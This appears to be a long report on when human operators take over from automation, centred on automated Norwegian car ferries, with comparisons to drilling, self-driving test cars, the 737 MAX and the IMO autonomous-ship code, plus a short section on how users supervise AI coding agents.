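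In one study, anaesthetists had received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The team needed a particular display to follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and setting it up took an elaborate routine before every operation. Technicians plugged in cables, labelled and zeroed each channel, chose which channels to show and called up the right window. Staff came to call this display the "normal" screen. Anyone who saw only the finished display would have missed the work that made it usable.

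Hollnagel and Dekker also offer a reason why design tends to leave such work out. Engineers can describe a machine as a finite automaton, which has a set of states, a set of inputs it recognises, and rules that fix the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. When the *Korsvika* nears the dock, for example, pressing AUTO DOCK starts the docking, and if the operator presses nothing, the ferry stops and holds its position. Since only recognised inputs have the intended effect, the designer ends up treating the person as an automaton too, one that reads each message as intended and responds with one of the recognised inputs.

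The crews whom Aalberg and colleagues studied found a gap in that list. When they wanted to wait for a berth, they deliberately ignored the docking alarms, using silence as a command. The designers had planned for silence as a failure to respond, and the software could not distinguish a captain who was waiting from one who had collapsed.

If the theory is that work as imagined always differs from work as done, though, then finding a difference on Norwegian ferries does not confirm it, and no workplace could count against it. Hollnagel and Dekker make a similar complaint about folk models. To be useful here, the theory has to predict which differences will arise and why.

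"Mutual misconceptions" are designers' mistaken beliefs about operators and their surroundings, and operators' mistaken beliefs about designers and their intentions. Busby and Hibberd (2002) wrote about them in *Mutual misconceptions between designers and operators of hazardous systems*. A guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *Mutual misconceptions between designers and operators of hazardous installations*, describes these beliefs as central to many accidents.

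*Developing a Database to Alleviate the Presence of Mutual Misconceptions Between Designers* (Das, Chung and colleagues, 2001), an early part of this work, traces 50 accidents back to the beliefs that might lie behind them. One happened at a plant that fed ethylene oxide into hot glycerol. The mixture had to be above 115 °C to react and below 125 °C to be safe. The pressure rose, a sign that the chemicals weren't reacting. The operator decided that the temperature gauge was reading low and added heat, and the system later exploded. Das and colleagues attribute four misconceptions to the designer, including the beliefs that nobody would run the plant with a faulty instrument and that operators would diagnose its state correctly. The operator may have trusted the design to block any dangerous action.

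That "may" matters because, as Das and colleagues acknowledge, accident reports rarely show what anyone was thinking, and the operator might simply have forgotten the procedure. The researchers inferred the beliefs afterwards, knowing the outcome.

A study of 50 different accidents in oil and gas drilling is more directly relevant to the ferries. In *Effects that Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, Busby and Hughes (2003) identified 116 barriers, meaning anything that had prevented, or should have prevented, an accident, and examined what had defeated them. One was a heavy watertight door that a designer had made slow so that people could get out of its way. Because it was slow, people in a hurry opened it only partly, and it crushed somebody as it closed. Another was an automatic cut-off, installed in case an operator occasionally forgot to stop filling a tank. An operator saw the device and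 reasoned that it was safe to walk away.

In cases like the cut-off, Busby and Hughes found that designers and operators agreed about what the device did but not about what it was for. Designers saw it as an extra layer of protection, while operators saw it as a chance to save effort or use that effort elsewhere. This also describes the ferry crews who used a safeguard as a way to queue.

Busby and Hughes suggest two causes. The first is that designers start with a purpose and work towards a mechanism, while operators meet the mechanism first and have to guess its purpose. The second is that when designers hear about an accident, they tend to blame the operator's character before the situation, like most people judging others, and so learn less from it than they could.

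Both collections contain only accidents, so it is impossible to tell how often such differences do harm. The ferry crews' improvisations may well have made the work easier and safer. These beliefs are also hard to find by interviewing people, because a designer who has never thought about discretionary takeovers can't report having left them out. Busby and Chung (2003), in *In what ways are designers' and operators' reasonable-world assumptions not reasonable assumptions?*, concentrated on assumptions that people's actions imply but that nobody states.

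### Different workplaces or different words

The designers and navigators may not really disagree, although all these explanations assume they do. The designers had a control room on land in mind, and the navigators a ship's bridge. Someone on land might be attending to another ship when a problem arose, which would explain Alexander's worry about speed. Veitch and colleagues argue that work on land will involve the same core activities as work on the bridge, with more automation and at a distance. But the distance might be the important difference. An operator on land can't feel the ferry roll and, unless a screen shows the roll, may have no reason to think about the passengers.

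It is also possible that the groups had the same job in mind, since differences in training could easily explain why they used different words for it. Unlike people who sail ferries, people who study control rooms pick up "the loop" and "situation awareness" from textbooks.

Neither possibility explains away all of the difference. Navigators did take over for wind and for ambulances, whatever those takeovers are called, and the unplanned use of the holding position happened on ferries already in service. On the evidence so far, the difference between the workplaces probably explains most of the difference in wording. What each group was trying to achieve better explains the discretionary takeovers. There is only weak evidence that navigators' minds work differently from the designers' models, or that a lost sense of agency produced the word "backup".

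### Telling the explanations apart

A better study would ask designers and navigators about the same ferry. Researchers could show both groups recordings of its crossings, some uneventful, some with a small boat in the way, some in strong wind and one with an ambulance waiting. At several points they would pause the recording and ask whether the person on the bridge should take over, why, and what that person's role is. With a few additions, the same material could distinguish between all the explanations.

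| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different workplaces | The groups' answers match once they are discussing the same ship |
| Different words | Both groups choose the same takeovers for the same reasons but name the role differently |
| Different models of deciding | Navigators choose well even when they can't answer questions about the traffic and what it will do next |
| Loss of agency | The same navigators call themselves backups more readily after automatic crossings than after steering by hand |
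| Different purposes | Designers recommend taking over for comfort, but leave it out when asked to write requirements for approval |
| Work as imagined | Designers predict wrongly when navigators will take over, and predict better after a few days aboard |

The last two results would call for different remedies. Designers who don't know about takeovers in wind need to spend time on a bridge, while those who know about them but leave them out need a way to write them into a specification and a regulator willing to accept one without a timed requirement.

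## Checking whether the gap exists in a given workplace

A design team or safety assessor can find out fairly quickly whether their own designers and operators understand takeovers differently. They can ask both groups about the same takeovers, watch some of them happen and compare the answers. Aalberg and colleagues typically spent only a day and a half on each ferry, and learned that crews deliberately ignored alarms while queuing for a berth.

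### Choosing the takeovers and the people

The assessor starts by listing perhaps four to six takeovers, each described precisely enough that everyone pictures the same event. For example, the assessor might write "the docking alarm sounds and another ferry is still at the berth" rather than "loss of automation", which is too vague.

The specification and the alarm list include the takeovers that the system requests, but not the ones that operators start themselves. To find those, the assessor needs to visit the workplace before writing any questions. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) did this for *Work with AI and Work for AI*, a study of safety drivers employed by companies in China to supervise self-driving cars during public road tests. Two of the researchers watched the drivers at work and used what they saw to plan the interviews.

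The list should include a discretionary takeover, such as steering by hand in wind, and a time when the operator noticed something odd but left the automation running. One of the safety drivers admitted to doing this occasionally on empty roads to see how the car would behave.

Interviews should cover the people on the design side who decided when the alarm sounds and what happens if nobody answers it, as well as operators from several shifts. Aalberg and colleagues heard about the ignored alarms from more than one shift, so they could tell that the practice had spread beyond one captain. Whoever wrote the operating procedures should also be interviewed, because that person often belongs to neither the supplier nor the bridge crew.

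### Asking about events

Designers and operators should give their accounts separately, before either group has heard the other's. Everyone gets the same four questions about each takeover:

- What starts it?
- What does the person need to know at that moment?
- How long does it take, and how much longer could the person have waited?
- Who would have to explain it if it went wrong?

Operators describe the last time the automation handed control back to them, beginning with what they noticed first. Designers describe what they expect to happen. Then each group guesses the other's answers. For example, a designer might estimate how often operators take over when no alarm has sounded, and an operator might guess why the alarm sounds when it does. A wrong guess can reveal an unstated assumption.

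Operators could get into trouble for some honest answers. Eight of the 26 safety drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them over accidents, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that such pressure may have kept some drivers from admitting lapses. A captain who describes ignoring an alarm may be admitting to a breach of company rules. The assessor therefore has to decide who will see the answers before asking any questions, and keep managers out of the room.

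### Watching the work

Observation reveals takeovers that nobody thought to mention and corrects people's memories of those they did mention. For each takeover, the observer notes the time, the alarms up to that point, what the operator was doing just before, and any reason the operator gives. The observer can use the system's log to confirm the times but not the reasons.

Aalberg and colleagues also sat in on coffee breaks, shift changes and troubleshooting, when crews talk about how they do things. On one ferry the charging port wouldn't open, and the captain rang a colleague on a sister ship to warn him. They then discussed which of two charging buttons caused less trouble.

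The choice of days affects what an observer sees. Someone who visits only in calm weather won't see anyone take over because of wind, and may conclude that nobody does.

### One takeover, side by side

The docking alarm on the automated ferries is a good example because both the intended response and one captain's actual response are on record. The alarm prompts the navigator to take manual control or start automatic docking. Aalberg's slides in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* give the written safety procedure, which says that at any alarm from the automatic crossing system, "the navigator shall take over control". But the captain who liked to glide in to the dock waited for the third or fourth alarm.

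| | System and written procedure | Captain's account |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it? | The first alarm | The third or fourth alarm |
| What must the person know? | That the alarm calls for a response | The ferry's speed, how it will glide in, and that taking over early means accelerating to keep it out of manoeuvring mode |
| How long does it take? | No figure given | No figure given, but long enough to let two or three alarms pass |
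| Who answers for it? | The navigator | Still the navigator, who would now have to explain the ignored alarms |

The entries in the left-hand column come from documents and a description of the system, not from its designers. The last entry in the right-hand column is an inference from the written rule. The fieldwork covered two companies, so the rule and the captain may also belong to different ones.

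Even so, the comparison reveals a discrepancy that talking to captains alone would have missed. Read literally, the procedure requires the navigator to take control at every alarm, but the alarm also gives the navigator the option of starting automatic docking. The supplier and the shipping company may disagree about this takeover with each other as well as with the bridge crew.

The missing times are worth measuring. Suppose the alarms come 20 seconds apart and the ferry is doing 10 knots, which is about 5 metres a second. Waiting from the first alarm to the fourth then uses up

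*3 intervals × 20 seconds × 5 metres per second = 300 metres*

of the approach. Aalberg and colleagues think that this habit probably does reduce the safety margin, mainly because the ferry arrives faster. They take a kinder view of crews who let the ferry stop itself in fog or in a queue. But they warn that a captain can't know everything that a complicated system will do when someone uses it in a way its designers never intended.

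### Taking the differences back

The assessor then shows the table to both groups and asks each about the rows that don't match. The assessor could ask the designers why a captain who obeys the first alarm has to accelerate, and whether the alarm could come later. The assessor could ask the captains what they would do if another boat appeared between the second alarm and the fourth.

Some mismatches will turn out to be misunderstandings by the assessor. For the rest, the workplace has to decide whether to change the design, the written rule or the practice, or to leave all three alone and record why. For the docking alarm, the easiest fix would be to rewrite the rule to match the captains' habit, but that would make the faster approach official. Enforcing the rule would bring back the awkward burst of acceleration. Moving the alarm might solve both problems, but only the designers can say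 whether that is possible.

### Mistakes that spoil the comparison

A questionnaire about how people feel about automation is quick and can measure whether they trust their equipment, but it doesn't measure when they take over. In a 2023 survey of seafarers on Norwegian ships, 2,016 bridge officers gave an average score of 4.08 out of 5 to statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". The captain who waits for the fourth alarm might well give a 5, and so might a colleague who always responds to the first.

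Managers are easier to reach than operators, but they can describe company policy accurately and still be wrong about what operators do. Some companies told their safety drivers to hold back so that engineers could see how the car would react to a problem, while others told them to take over at the slightest doubt. Drivers mostly followed these instructions when little was at stake, but not in an emergency. "If I feel danger, I will take over control," one said, adding that there was no time to think about what the company wanted.

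The third mistake is to ask one group about a future system and the other about the present one, as happened in the 2022 ferry interviews. The same seafarers' survey suggests that this can be very misleading. Nearly 7,000 seafarers gave an average of only 2.19 out of 5 to statements that more automation and self-driving ships would make seafaring safer. The two averages come from different statements and from overlapping but different groups, so the exact difference shouldn't be given much weight. Still, seafarers seem to distrust future automation even though they trust what they use now.

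### Studies that heard from both sides

None of the published studies from other workplaces covers both designers' and operators' views of the same takeover in the same system. The closest is a study of offshore drilling, *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023). The researchers interviewed 27 people connected with two projects to automate drilling, one of which also put robots on the drill floor. The interviewees included people from the rigs, the suppliers and the oil companies, as well as human factors experts.

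The sharpest disagreement was over training. Some of the suppliers' staff said there was no need for it once the robots had arrived. Crew members wanted to practise in a simulator, especially for situations near the automation's limits, because they had so little experience of them. When a system did reach its limits, it switched itself off, and the operator had to decide what to do next with a poor understanding of what had been happening.

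This is a related and serious gap. The ferry designers at least pictured a person who would have to catch up quickly, while a supplier who sees no need for training probably isn't picturing an operator taking over at all.

Drilling crews also sometimes left systems unused, or switched them off, when the automation could have done the job. Holen and colleagues suggest that these operators may not have understood the systems or may have lacked confidence in them. That is possible, but a list of times when somebody switched off a working system would also include a ferry captain who steers by hand in wind. Asking drillers about the last time they chose not to use a working system would help to tell the two cases apart.

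Some of what the projects did is also encouraging. One supplier had built a full-scale test site where crews could practise taking over by hand. In one project, a team visited the rigs afterwards to find out how people were using the system and what they thought it was doing, which is most of the procedure described above. But in an earlier project, the developers built a pipe-handling robot without involving users enough, and it went back to shore after the crew refused to use it.

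A different disagreement concerns whether a ferry's crew or a control room on land should be in charge. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits, observation and interviews in the Nordic countries. The 44 participants included 27 with a background in navigation and 17 engineers or technical experts. Some of the navigators thought that people on board should keep control of manoeuvring for now. A fleet engineer instead proposed that the control room be in charge from the start and the crew take control only when necessary.

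Under the engineer's plan, the crew would still be a backup, but to people on land rather than to software. Man and Persson found that the rules for passing control between ship and shore were largely undefined, and participants worried that this could lead to hesitation or conflicting actions in an emergency. The disagreement shows a related gap at most, because it is about authority and is between people who would work in the system, not between its designers and its users. It also concerns arrangements that mostly don't exist yet.

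Ships' engineers said they noticed some developing faults by sound or smell before any alarm went off, which is relevant to takeovers today. If a designer said such a takeover starts with the alarm, an engineer could truthfully say it started earlier, with the smell of burning insulation.

### Studies that heard from one side

For *Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation*, Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian (2023) interviewed 14 design experts who worked in or with industries such as oil and gas, shipping and aviation. Each interview lasted one to two hours, and the team analysed written notes. The experts complained of "technology for technology's sake" and said it was hard to reach suitable users early enough in a project. Another worry raised in the interviews was that automation turns the operator into a bored, passive observer. Vatn and colleagues note that this matches what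 ferry navigators said about being a backup.

This study can't show a gap because it includes no operators. If anything, it is slight evidence against one, since these experts shared the navigators' concerns. But the experts came from a network of people interested in human factors, so they were probably more alert to operators' problems than most designers. Their difficulty in reaching users also suggests a practical reason why other designers might not know how operators work.

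The fieldwork on six car ferries has the opposite limitation, since it includes no designers. Its observations, as well as its interviews, show a gap between intended and actual takeovers, which is related to the gap in the 2022 interviews. The shipping companies hadn't specified what a newcomer must learn about taking over, either. On one ferry, the captain said the crew had decided for themselves that new navigators must master the autopilot, the automatic crossing system and steering by hand.

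Aalberg, Holen and colleagues (2024) used interviews from the same nine days aboard for a separate paper on trust, *Does it do the same as we would?* Aalberg's slides give the number of interviewees as 31 in one place and 33 in another; the first ferry paper also gives 33. The trust paper therefore covers the same crews and isn't an independent case.

It does add a third way of describing the job, because the officers thought of the automation as a tool. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, they trusted it because they could switch it on and off as they saw fit. "Backup" suggests that the machine does the work and the person supports it, whereas a person using a tool does the work with the machine's help. Someone who puts down a tool to finish a job by hand hasn't intervened in anything, which may be why the captains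 saw so little need to justify steering manually. Similar officers on similar ferries might use either word, depending on whether they were discussing a quiet crossing or a windy one.

The term "backup" fits safety drivers less well. From March to July 2022, Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers who had worked for a total of eight companies. Some of the cars alerted the driver to take over in situations the cars couldn't handle. Others went into a safe state by themselves, for instance by pulling over. In both cases, the driver's main duty was to judge the danger and step in before the car got into trouble. Twenty-four of the 26 said supervising took much more attention than driving.

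They had reasons to stay alert that a ferry captain on a quiet crossing lacks. City traffic is unpredictable, a mistake could injure them, and they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. Each software update could also change the car's behaviour, and the engineers often described the changes only roughly. Boredom may therefore depend more on the work than on supervising itself.

The drivers and their companies did differ over what a takeover was for. Engineers used records of takeovers to find faults, so a driver who stepped in early might keep the car safe but spoil the data. Most of the drivers (21) preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. The possibility of blame made the decision harder. One driver explained that someone who took over before a crash might be blamed for causing it, while someone who didn't would have failed to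 do the job. This is a related gap, but it is more between workers and employers than between workers and designers, and the companies' side is known only from what the drivers said.

The largest body of evidence contains the least detail about particular takeovers. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*, Aalberg and Kongsvik (2026) analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates and identified 12 topics. They used a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same answers. Many answers dealt with the reliability of the technology. Aalberg was surprised by how many officers were most concerned about losing their own skills, or becoming mentally lazy from "just sitting there".

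The answers can't establish a gap because nobody asked designers the same question. They suggest a subject to raise with both groups, especially since some drilling suppliers dismissed training altogether. One officer didn't want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if it didn't use "the 'bad weather route' like we do". A designer could begin the next interview by asking about that comment.

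### Supervising software agents

People who supervise AI coding agents, which write and run software by themselves, can approve each step or let the agent work and interrupt it when necessary. Anthropic originally set its agent, Claude Code, to ask permission before every action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let it run without these approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5 percent for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

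Some of the interruptions were discretionary takeovers. In 7 percent of all interruptions, the user wanted to do the next step personally, such as testing or releasing the program.

Users also seem to care more about plans than about individual steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out a particular action. *Hedwig* (2026) found a similar preference in a small survey, where 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and another two only when something risky or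 unexpected happened.

Another related gap is between the role a product gave its users and the one they adopted. Anthropic's designers could see this gap in their own records. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking of actions the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing the default of asking the user each time.

Usage records don't show people's reasons. A user who approves 97 percent of requests may have read them all and agreed, or may be clicking without looking, which Anthropic suspects is common. Interviews can reveal those reasons. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who did some of the checking themselves, although an agent could have done it, because they wanted to keep understanding their own software.

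## Deciding when a person takes over and who answers for the result

Interviews and observation will reveal most of the takeovers that already happen, but a designer also has to find the ones that haven't happened yet. For each one, the designer must decide who may start it, whether the automation can resist it, how control goes back, and what the ship does if nobody acts. These decisions also affect who should answer for the result, since it is unfair to blame a captain for not using a control that didn't work.

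### Listing the occasions

A person may take over from the automation for several reasons. The plan may call for it, as when a navigator docks by hand after an automatic crossing. The automation may detect that it has reached a limit, or a person may notice something that the sensors miss. A person may also take over by choice. Cases where a takeover is due but nobody responds matter too, because the ship has to do something in the meantime.

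A designer can look for each of these in every phase of the voyage. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security in autonomous maritime systems* analyses a Norwegian car ferry with the same capacity as the *Korsvika* and divides its trip into departure, transit and arrival. The navigator steers out of the harbour by hand. In transit, the ferry can follow a preprogrammed path automatically, but the system needs the navigator's approval to change route. On arrival, either the system or the navigator docks the ferry. The table below covers a ferry of this type.

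| How the need arises | Examples | Would a design built only around emergencies cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan calls for it | Docking by hand; a practice crossing | No |
| The automation detects a limit | Loss of the position signal; wind above the design limit | Yes |
| Only a person notices | A small boat; a screen that no longer matches the view from the window | Only if the designer expects people to act without an alarm |
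| A person prefers to steer | Steering across the waves for comfort; an ambulance run | No |
| Nobody responds | An unanswered docking alert; a navigator who collapses halfway across | The first, but probably not the second |

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find hazards that arise from how people and software control a system, even when no part has broken. The analyst takes one control action at a time and asks what happens if nobody performs it, if somebody performs it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, and if it stops too soon or goes on too long. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, includes STPA among the methods it suggests in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code is voluntary and doesn't apply to ferries, but a ferry designer can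 still use it as a checklist.

A navigator may have to press MANUAL to avoid a small boat that the ferry's system can't detect. If nobody presses the button, the ferry may hit the boat, and pressing it late leaves too little room to slow down. If someone leans on the button by accident near the quay, nobody may realise that the ferry now needs steering. If the navigator presses AUTO CROSS while the boat is still ahead, the ferry speeds up again on its old route, and no alarm sounds because the boat is still undetected. This last hazard is easy to overlook because the takeover seems to be over by then.

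### What an emergency-only design would miss

A designer who thinks only of emergencies will provide an alarm and a large button. A captain who wants to take over for another reason, such as to steer across the waves, can use the same button. But nobody will have worked out the drawbacks of these takeovers or how they end.

Steering for comfort takes time. Suppose a direct crossing takes 25 minutes, and the navigator steers 20 degrees to one side of the direct line for the first half and 20 degrees to the other side for the second, at the same speed. The crossing then takes

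*25 / cos 20° = 26.6 minutes*

which is about a minute and a half longer. That is a small price for fewer falls on the passenger deck. But several ferries share the *Korsvika*'s route, and Veitch and colleagues note that one late ferry can force the next to wait outside the dock. The company should therefore decide in advance how much delay it will accept for comfort, so that captains don't have to guess.

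An ambulance run costs energy instead. Suppose a ferry that normally crosses at 12 knots can do 15. The 25-minute crossing then takes 20 minutes. As a rough rule, the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed, so the energy for a fixed distance rises with the square:

*(15 / 12)² = 1.56*

The ferry uses about 56 percent more energy to save five minutes. That is worth it for a critically ill patient, but software that minimises energy would not speed up unless somebody entered information about the ambulance. On a battery ferry, the captain would also need to know whether enough charge remained.

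A designer could turn both takeovers into automatic functions, with an "urgent" speed setting for ambulances and a gentler route for rough weather. IMO's code describes a system close to the second, which measures the ship's motions, raises an alert when they exceed preset limits, and suggests a change of speed or course to suit the waves. Those limits would need to be much stricter on a ferry where passengers walk about than on a ship whose cargo is lashed down. The captain would still have to decide when comfort mattered more than the timetable.

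No list will be complete. One seafarer quoted by Norwegian SciTech News objected, "Completely unforeseen events cannot be replaced by a matrix." The best answer is a final entry for everything else that lets a navigator take over without giving a reason. The *Korsvika*'s crew already had this freedom. Robin said, "there's no one that says you have to use auto-crossing."

### Who may start a takeover

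The entries below are one reasonable set of choices for a ferry with a navigator and a lookout on the bridge. Crews already take over for small boats, waves and ambulances, and the *Korsvika* already stops short of the dock if nobody answers the docking alert. The other entries are suggestions.

| Occasion | Who may start it | May the automation resist? | How control goes back | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
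| Docking by hand | Navigator | No | Navigator restarts the automation after the next departure | Ferry stops short of the dock and holds position |
| Lost position signal | Automation asks, navigator accepts | No, and it should keep what control it can until someone accepts | Navigator restarts it once the signal is reliable again | A fallback state that doesn't need the signal |
| Small boat ahead | Navigator; the lookout may stop the ferry | No | Navigator restarts it when the boat is clear | Nothing, unless the system can detect the boat |
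| Rough crossing | Navigator | No | Navigator approves the path back to the route | Automatic crossing continues |
| Ambulance aboard | Captain | No, but it may warn that the battery is low | Navigator restarts it after the run | Automatic crossing continues at normal speed |
| Navigator doesn't respond | Lookout, or the software after an unanswered check | No | Only a qualified navigator can restart it | Ferry stops if that is safe, and alerts others |

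The lookout on the *Korsvika* is usually a bosun, not a licensed navigator. A button that stops the ferry would therefore be more useful to the lookout than one that gives them control of the thrusters. Stopping in a busy channel can also be dangerous, so the crew would need to agree beforehand when the lookout should press the button.

### When automation resists

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. On both flights the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Veitch and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to crews not knowing how to override the system, which they blame on its hasty introduction.

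This fits the first crash better than the second. The pilots' manuals didn't describe MCAS before the first crash. Pilots could raise the nose with switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they let go, the software could lower it again. A separate pair of switches cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. The day before the first crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used those switches and landed safely. The crew in the second crash used them too. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to bring the nose up, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel far enough. They apparently restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again.

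An override therefore works only if crews know about the automatic system and recognise when it is acting, the override stays in force until they end it, and they are physically able to steer afterwards. On a ferry, an assessor could ask whether any other automatic function can still move the thrusters after someone presses MANUAL, and whether the handles would work if the computer running the crossing had failed. IMO's code recommends an override that is simple to use, independent of the system it overrides, and effective immediately.

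If a navigator startled by an alarm turns towards the danger, software that blocks the turn could prevent an accident. But the software may be relying on the same faulty sensor that made the takeover necessary, as MCAS was. On a ferry whose automation can't detect small boats, blocking a sudden turn could also cause the collision that the navigator was trying to avoid. A warning is better there, because the navigator can ignore it.

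Refusal makes more sense when two people could steer from different places. If a captain on board and an operator on land both had control, they might send opposite commands. Under the code, only one location can have control at a time, and both the ship and the control centre should show clearly which one has it. The system therefore has to reject commands from the other location. The designer still has to decide who gets control when both want it. On a passenger ferry, the captain should probably be able to take control without permission from shore, if only because the connection might fail.

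### Giving control back

The automation should always disengage when a navigator takes over, but it should re-engage only when conditions are within its design limits. Under IMO's code, an automatic system should be able to detect whether it is operating within those limits. If the wind is too strong or the position signal is missing, pressing AUTO CROSS should show the reason instead of starting the automation.

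The ferry may also be some way off its route by then. A navigator who steers 20 degrees off the direct line for five minutes at 12 knots covers one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, and ends up

*1,852 × sin 20° ≈ 630 metres*

to one side. If the automation turned sharply to rejoin the line, the ferry might roll in exactly the way the navigator had been trying to prevent. It would be better to have the navigator approve the path back before the automation takes over.

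### When nobody acts

Holding position works well for the *Korsvika* near the dock, where it has room to wait and a crew on board who can fix the problem. The plan for the rest of the crossing needs more thought.

Under IMO's code, a ship is in a degraded state if one system goes outside its design limits but the ship as a whole can still operate safely. If the ship can't stay within its overall limits, it should enter a fallback state chosen in advance. If that isn't enough, the crew or operators turn to a contingency plan. A ferry with two position sensors would be degraded after losing one. After losing both, it would need a fallback state other than holding position, because it could no longer measure where it was.

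"How will the ship handle a total power outage?" another seafarer asked in the survey reported by Norwegian SciTech News. Without power the thrusters stop and the ferry drifts. An anchor might hold it in shallow water, but many Norwegian fjords are too deep for that. The code allows for this by recommending more than one independent fallback state where the risks justify it. A designer should check, for each failure on the list, whether the fallback state depends on what has just failed.

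The most worrying entry is the navigator who collapses halfway across. A fallback state helps only if something triggers it. The *Korsvika*'s alert comes near the dock, and until then the software can let the ferry continue normally towards a boat that its sensors can't detect. The lookout is the main protection. Many ships also carry a watch alarm, which sounds if nobody on the bridge presses a reset button or shows other activity for a set time, usually between 3 and 12 minutes. That would be too slow for a nearby boat, but much better than waiting for the alert near the dock. Veitch and colleagues note that after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, US investigators criticised the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention as well as the limits of the system itself.

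Aalberg and colleagues saw crews ignore the docking alarms while queuing for a berth. As long as crews may leave an alarm unanswered to mean "wait here", the ferry can't treat the lack of a response as a reason to call for help. A separate button for waiting would solve this.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash and absorbs some of the force to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation instead of the person.

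One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States. The operators received much of the blame for misunderstanding what the reactor was doing. But they had been misled by a control room light, which showed only that a valve had been sent the signal to close. The valve was stuck open.

Ferry navigators seem to fit the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. Veitch and colleagues describe them as keeping their responsibility while losing the sense of agency that comes with steering. But a moral crumple zone also requires that the person had little real control when it mattered and got the blame anyway. The interviews include no accident and no misplaced blame, and navigators can still take over the steering at any moment by pressing MANUAL.

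Captains have always been responsible for their ships, even when the mate steers. This is the best argument against treating the backup role as unfair in itself. But a captain can question the mate, watch how the mate handles bad weather and decide when to stay on the bridge. Software is much harder to get to know that way, especially if the supplier can change it with an update.

Whether it is fair to blame the navigator therefore depends on the situation. If a sailing boat crosses ahead in clear weather, the navigator can see it, has a working button and knows that the automation won't avoid it, so it is reasonable to expect the navigator to act. If the automatic system instead failed a few metres from the quay while docking in thick fog, the navigator would still have the button but might not be able to see where to steer. Blaming the navigator for hitting the quay would then be close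 to what Elish describes.

The *Vikhammer* is a harder case. Magnus hadn't steered a crossing by hand for a year and a half, but he might have to do so with an ambulance on board. If he then handled the ferry badly, both he and the company should answer for it, because he would have made the mistake and the company would have let him get out of practice.

After the 737 MAX crashes, some commentators initially blamed the pilots, but later investigations concentrated on Boeing's design and on how the US regulator had approved it. A ferry company shouldn't rely on an inquiry years later to decide who was responsible. For each occasion on its list, it can ask whether the navigator would know when to take over, have time to do so, have a working control, and be in practice. If the answer to any of these is no, somebody other than the navigator is at least partly responsible, and the company should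 record who that is before the ferry enters service.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), member states can try it out before IMO introduces a mandatory version. IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The current code covers only cargo ships, so it does not apply to the Norwegian ferries.

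Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship at all times, whether people or software are steering. The master may be on land, but if anyone is on board, the master should be there too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time, and a new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command. Passenger ferries carry people whenever they are in service, so if IMO applied the same rule to them, they would have to keep a captain on board however good the automation became.

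Two neighbouring provisions on takeovers could lead to arguments after an accident. The first is that crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from automatic functions without risk to the task. The second is that they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control. A company could cite the first to argue that the operator should have been ready, and the operator could cite the second to argue that the warning came too late. The code does not define "ample" in seconds, so it would be wiser to settle what it means for a given ship during approval than after an accident.

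The code allows remote operators to keep watch from land, provided their qualifications are at least equal to those that the international convention on seafarers' training requires for their duties. National authorities may also treat a control centre as an extension of the ship's bridge for watchkeeping. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records one delegation's objection that nobody had enough experience of such centres to decide this yet. An operator approved to control one ship isn't automatically approved to control two, since adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the original approval.

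Saudi Arabia proposed including provisions on human-automation interaction, but the committee postponed the subject to an "experience-building phase", in which countries will report how the code works in practice. IMO planned to start designing that phase in December 2026. The committee also saw no need yet for separate rules on how a master may delegate duties. The Cook Islands complained that the code paid too little attention to the human element. That seems fair, since IMO has settled who is responsible before working out how people and automation should share the work.

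Even so, the code lets designers record discretionary takeovers in the "task allocation summary", a part of the approval paperwork that lists what people and machines do in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. A designer who knows that captains steer by hand in wind can include this under normal operation. The code also preserves the master's overriding authority, so they wouldn't have to declare an emergency before taking control.

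### The Lavik–Oppedal ferries

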